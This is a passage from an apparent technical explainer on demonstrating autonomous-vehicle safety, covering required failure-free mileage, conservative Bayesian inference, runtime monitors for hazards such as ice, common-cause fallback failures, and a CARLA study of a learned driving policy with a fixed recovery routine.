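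The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same for all 275 million miles. UN guidance on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. If the model has separate mechanisms, some of the earlier evidence might still hold after an update, but only for variables that the changed mechanism cannot affect. For example, if engineers retrain the wheeled robot's turning equation, this changes its predicted heading and, over the following steps, both position coordinates, so they would need to renew most of the evidence about its planned paths.

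### When can knowledge of the structure reduce the distance?

A causal model can help by splitting the probability of a rare failure into how often a more common condition occurs and how likely the car is to fail in it. Suppose a car can cause a death only when low sun shines into its cameras at an occupied crossing, and that this happens once every 10,000 miles. To stay below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the car must fail fatally in fewer than about one in 9,200 of these encounters. By the same formula, a test track could provide enough evidence with about 27,500 staged encounters without a failure, if they are independent and represent the real ones.

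This argument holds only if no other condition has an arrow to a fatal failure. If worn tyres also cause two deaths per 100 million miles, the car is more dangerous than the average human driver, but it can still pass all 27,500 staged encounters.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines uncertain prior evidence with a record of failure-free operation. The assessor needs to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε, not a complete prior distribution for the rate. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

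Let T be the target rate, with ε below T. The worst case places a probability of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above T, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a failure, the odds that the car meets the target are at least

θ / (1 − θ) · exp(n(T − ε))

A probability of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If T is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, the required distances are:

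| Prior confidence θ that the rate is at most ε | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence can thus cut the required distance of 275 million miles by more than half, while weak prior evidence does not reduce it. The two calculations measure slightly different things, because this one gives the probability that the car is safe. The prior evidence must also support a rate well below the target. If ε equals T, the exponent is zero, and no amount of driving can raise the guaranteed confidence above θ.

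To support a high θ, engineers would need a graph that has survived attempts to refute it, interventions whose results match its predictions, and measured failure rates in each dangerous condition. Staged encounters aren't enough, because they cover only the conditions that the graph already lists. If an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the list is complete, a conservative assessment can't exceed 80 per cent, even after a perfect record in staged tests. If those tests also show that the rate would be at most ε with a complete list, the car would still need 159 million failure-free miles, according to the table, in ordinary traffic, where unlisted conditions can occur.

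### Monitors and fallbacks

An assumption that held during testing can fail later, so the system has to check it during operation. On ice, the wheeled robot turns half as fast as commanded. If the command is 0.5 radians per second, the heading should change by 0.05 radians every tenth of a second but changes by only 0.025. A monitor can detect this by comparing the predicted turn with the measured one.

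The alarm can respond faster if the operator accepts more false alarms. Suppose the measured turn has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.014 radians. An alarm set at three standard deviations would typically detect the ice after 0.2 seconds, and one set at five would take 0.3 seconds. With ten checks per second on ordinary ground, the alarm set at three would go off by mistake about 97 times an hour, and the one set at five about once every two days.

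This monitor cannot detect the ice while the robot drives straight, because the predicted and measured turns are both zero. The first sign of ice would appear at the next bend. The robot could make a small test turn beforehand, or use a temperature sensor to decide when to slow down.

A monitor of this kind also needs a variable to compare. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better-calibrated probabilities cannot reveal a hazard that the model does not represent. It proposes passing the model's predictions, uncertainty and unconfirmed assumptions to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the planned action. The filter's own assumptions also need evidence.

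A separate fallback helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the planner. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its fallback misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, an error gets through about once in a million hours. But if glare blinds both in a tenth of the planner's errors, an error gets through about once in 92,000 hours, which is about eleven times as often. A fallback that uses radar would avoid this particular common cause.

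The fallback also needs a safe action. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. China's new standard therefore requires that a car be able to change lanes as part of its minimum-risk manoeuvre if the human driver fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A learned policy with a fixed fallback

*CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) combines a learned driving policy with a fixed recovery routine in the CARLA simulator. The routine takes over when the car collides, leaves the road, or stays almost stationary for more than 50 steps. It chooses from a short list of steering and throttle commands, some of which make the car reverse. A probabilistic model built on a causal graph estimates the collision risk of each command. During training, the policy receives a small extra reward in recovery when this estimated risk is low.

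Fatima and colleagues compared four versions in three settings, with 20 episodes for each combination. The table gives the average distance driven in metres.

| Version | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no recovery | 36.1 | 30.5 | 16.2 |
| Original policy, commands in fixed order | 22.3 | 33.0 | 9.5 |
| Retrained policy, commands in fixed order | 38.8 | 47.7 | 23.7 |
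| Retrained policy, commands ranked by risk | 38.2 | 44.4 | 22.5 |

Adding the recovery routine to the original policy reduced how far the car travelled on the straight road and at the T-junction. After the routine moved the car, the policy repeated the actions that had got it stuck. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback together with the policy it protects, even if each works well alone.

The retrained policy did much better with the same routine, but the causal model may not be the reason. The policy trained for up to 2,000 more episodes with the recovery routine, which the original policy had never encountered. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the benefit of causal training from the benefit of this experience. Comparing the policy with one retrained with the routine but without the risk-based reward would separate them. When the car used the risk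 estimates to choose its recovery commands, the results hardly changed.

One weakness of the estimates is that they are conditional probabilities rather than interventional ones. If cars in the driving logs reversed mostly when wedged against an obstacle missing from the recorded state, reversing would look more dangerous than it is.

The greater distance also came with many more collisions. The retrained policy with commands in fixed order averaged 3.95 collisions per episode on the straight road, 5.30 at the roundabout and 2.55 at the T-junction, compared with 0.85, 0.75 and 1.00 for the original policy without recovery. Fatima and colleagues call the collision counts "too high for safe deployment".

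Part of the problem is that the routine counts a recovery as successful once the car exceeds 5 km/h, whether or not it is safe to move. It also starts only after something has gone wrong. In the earlier rain example, a protective fallback would slow the car as soon as its stopping distance exceeded the range of its cameras, and would count a safe stop as a success.
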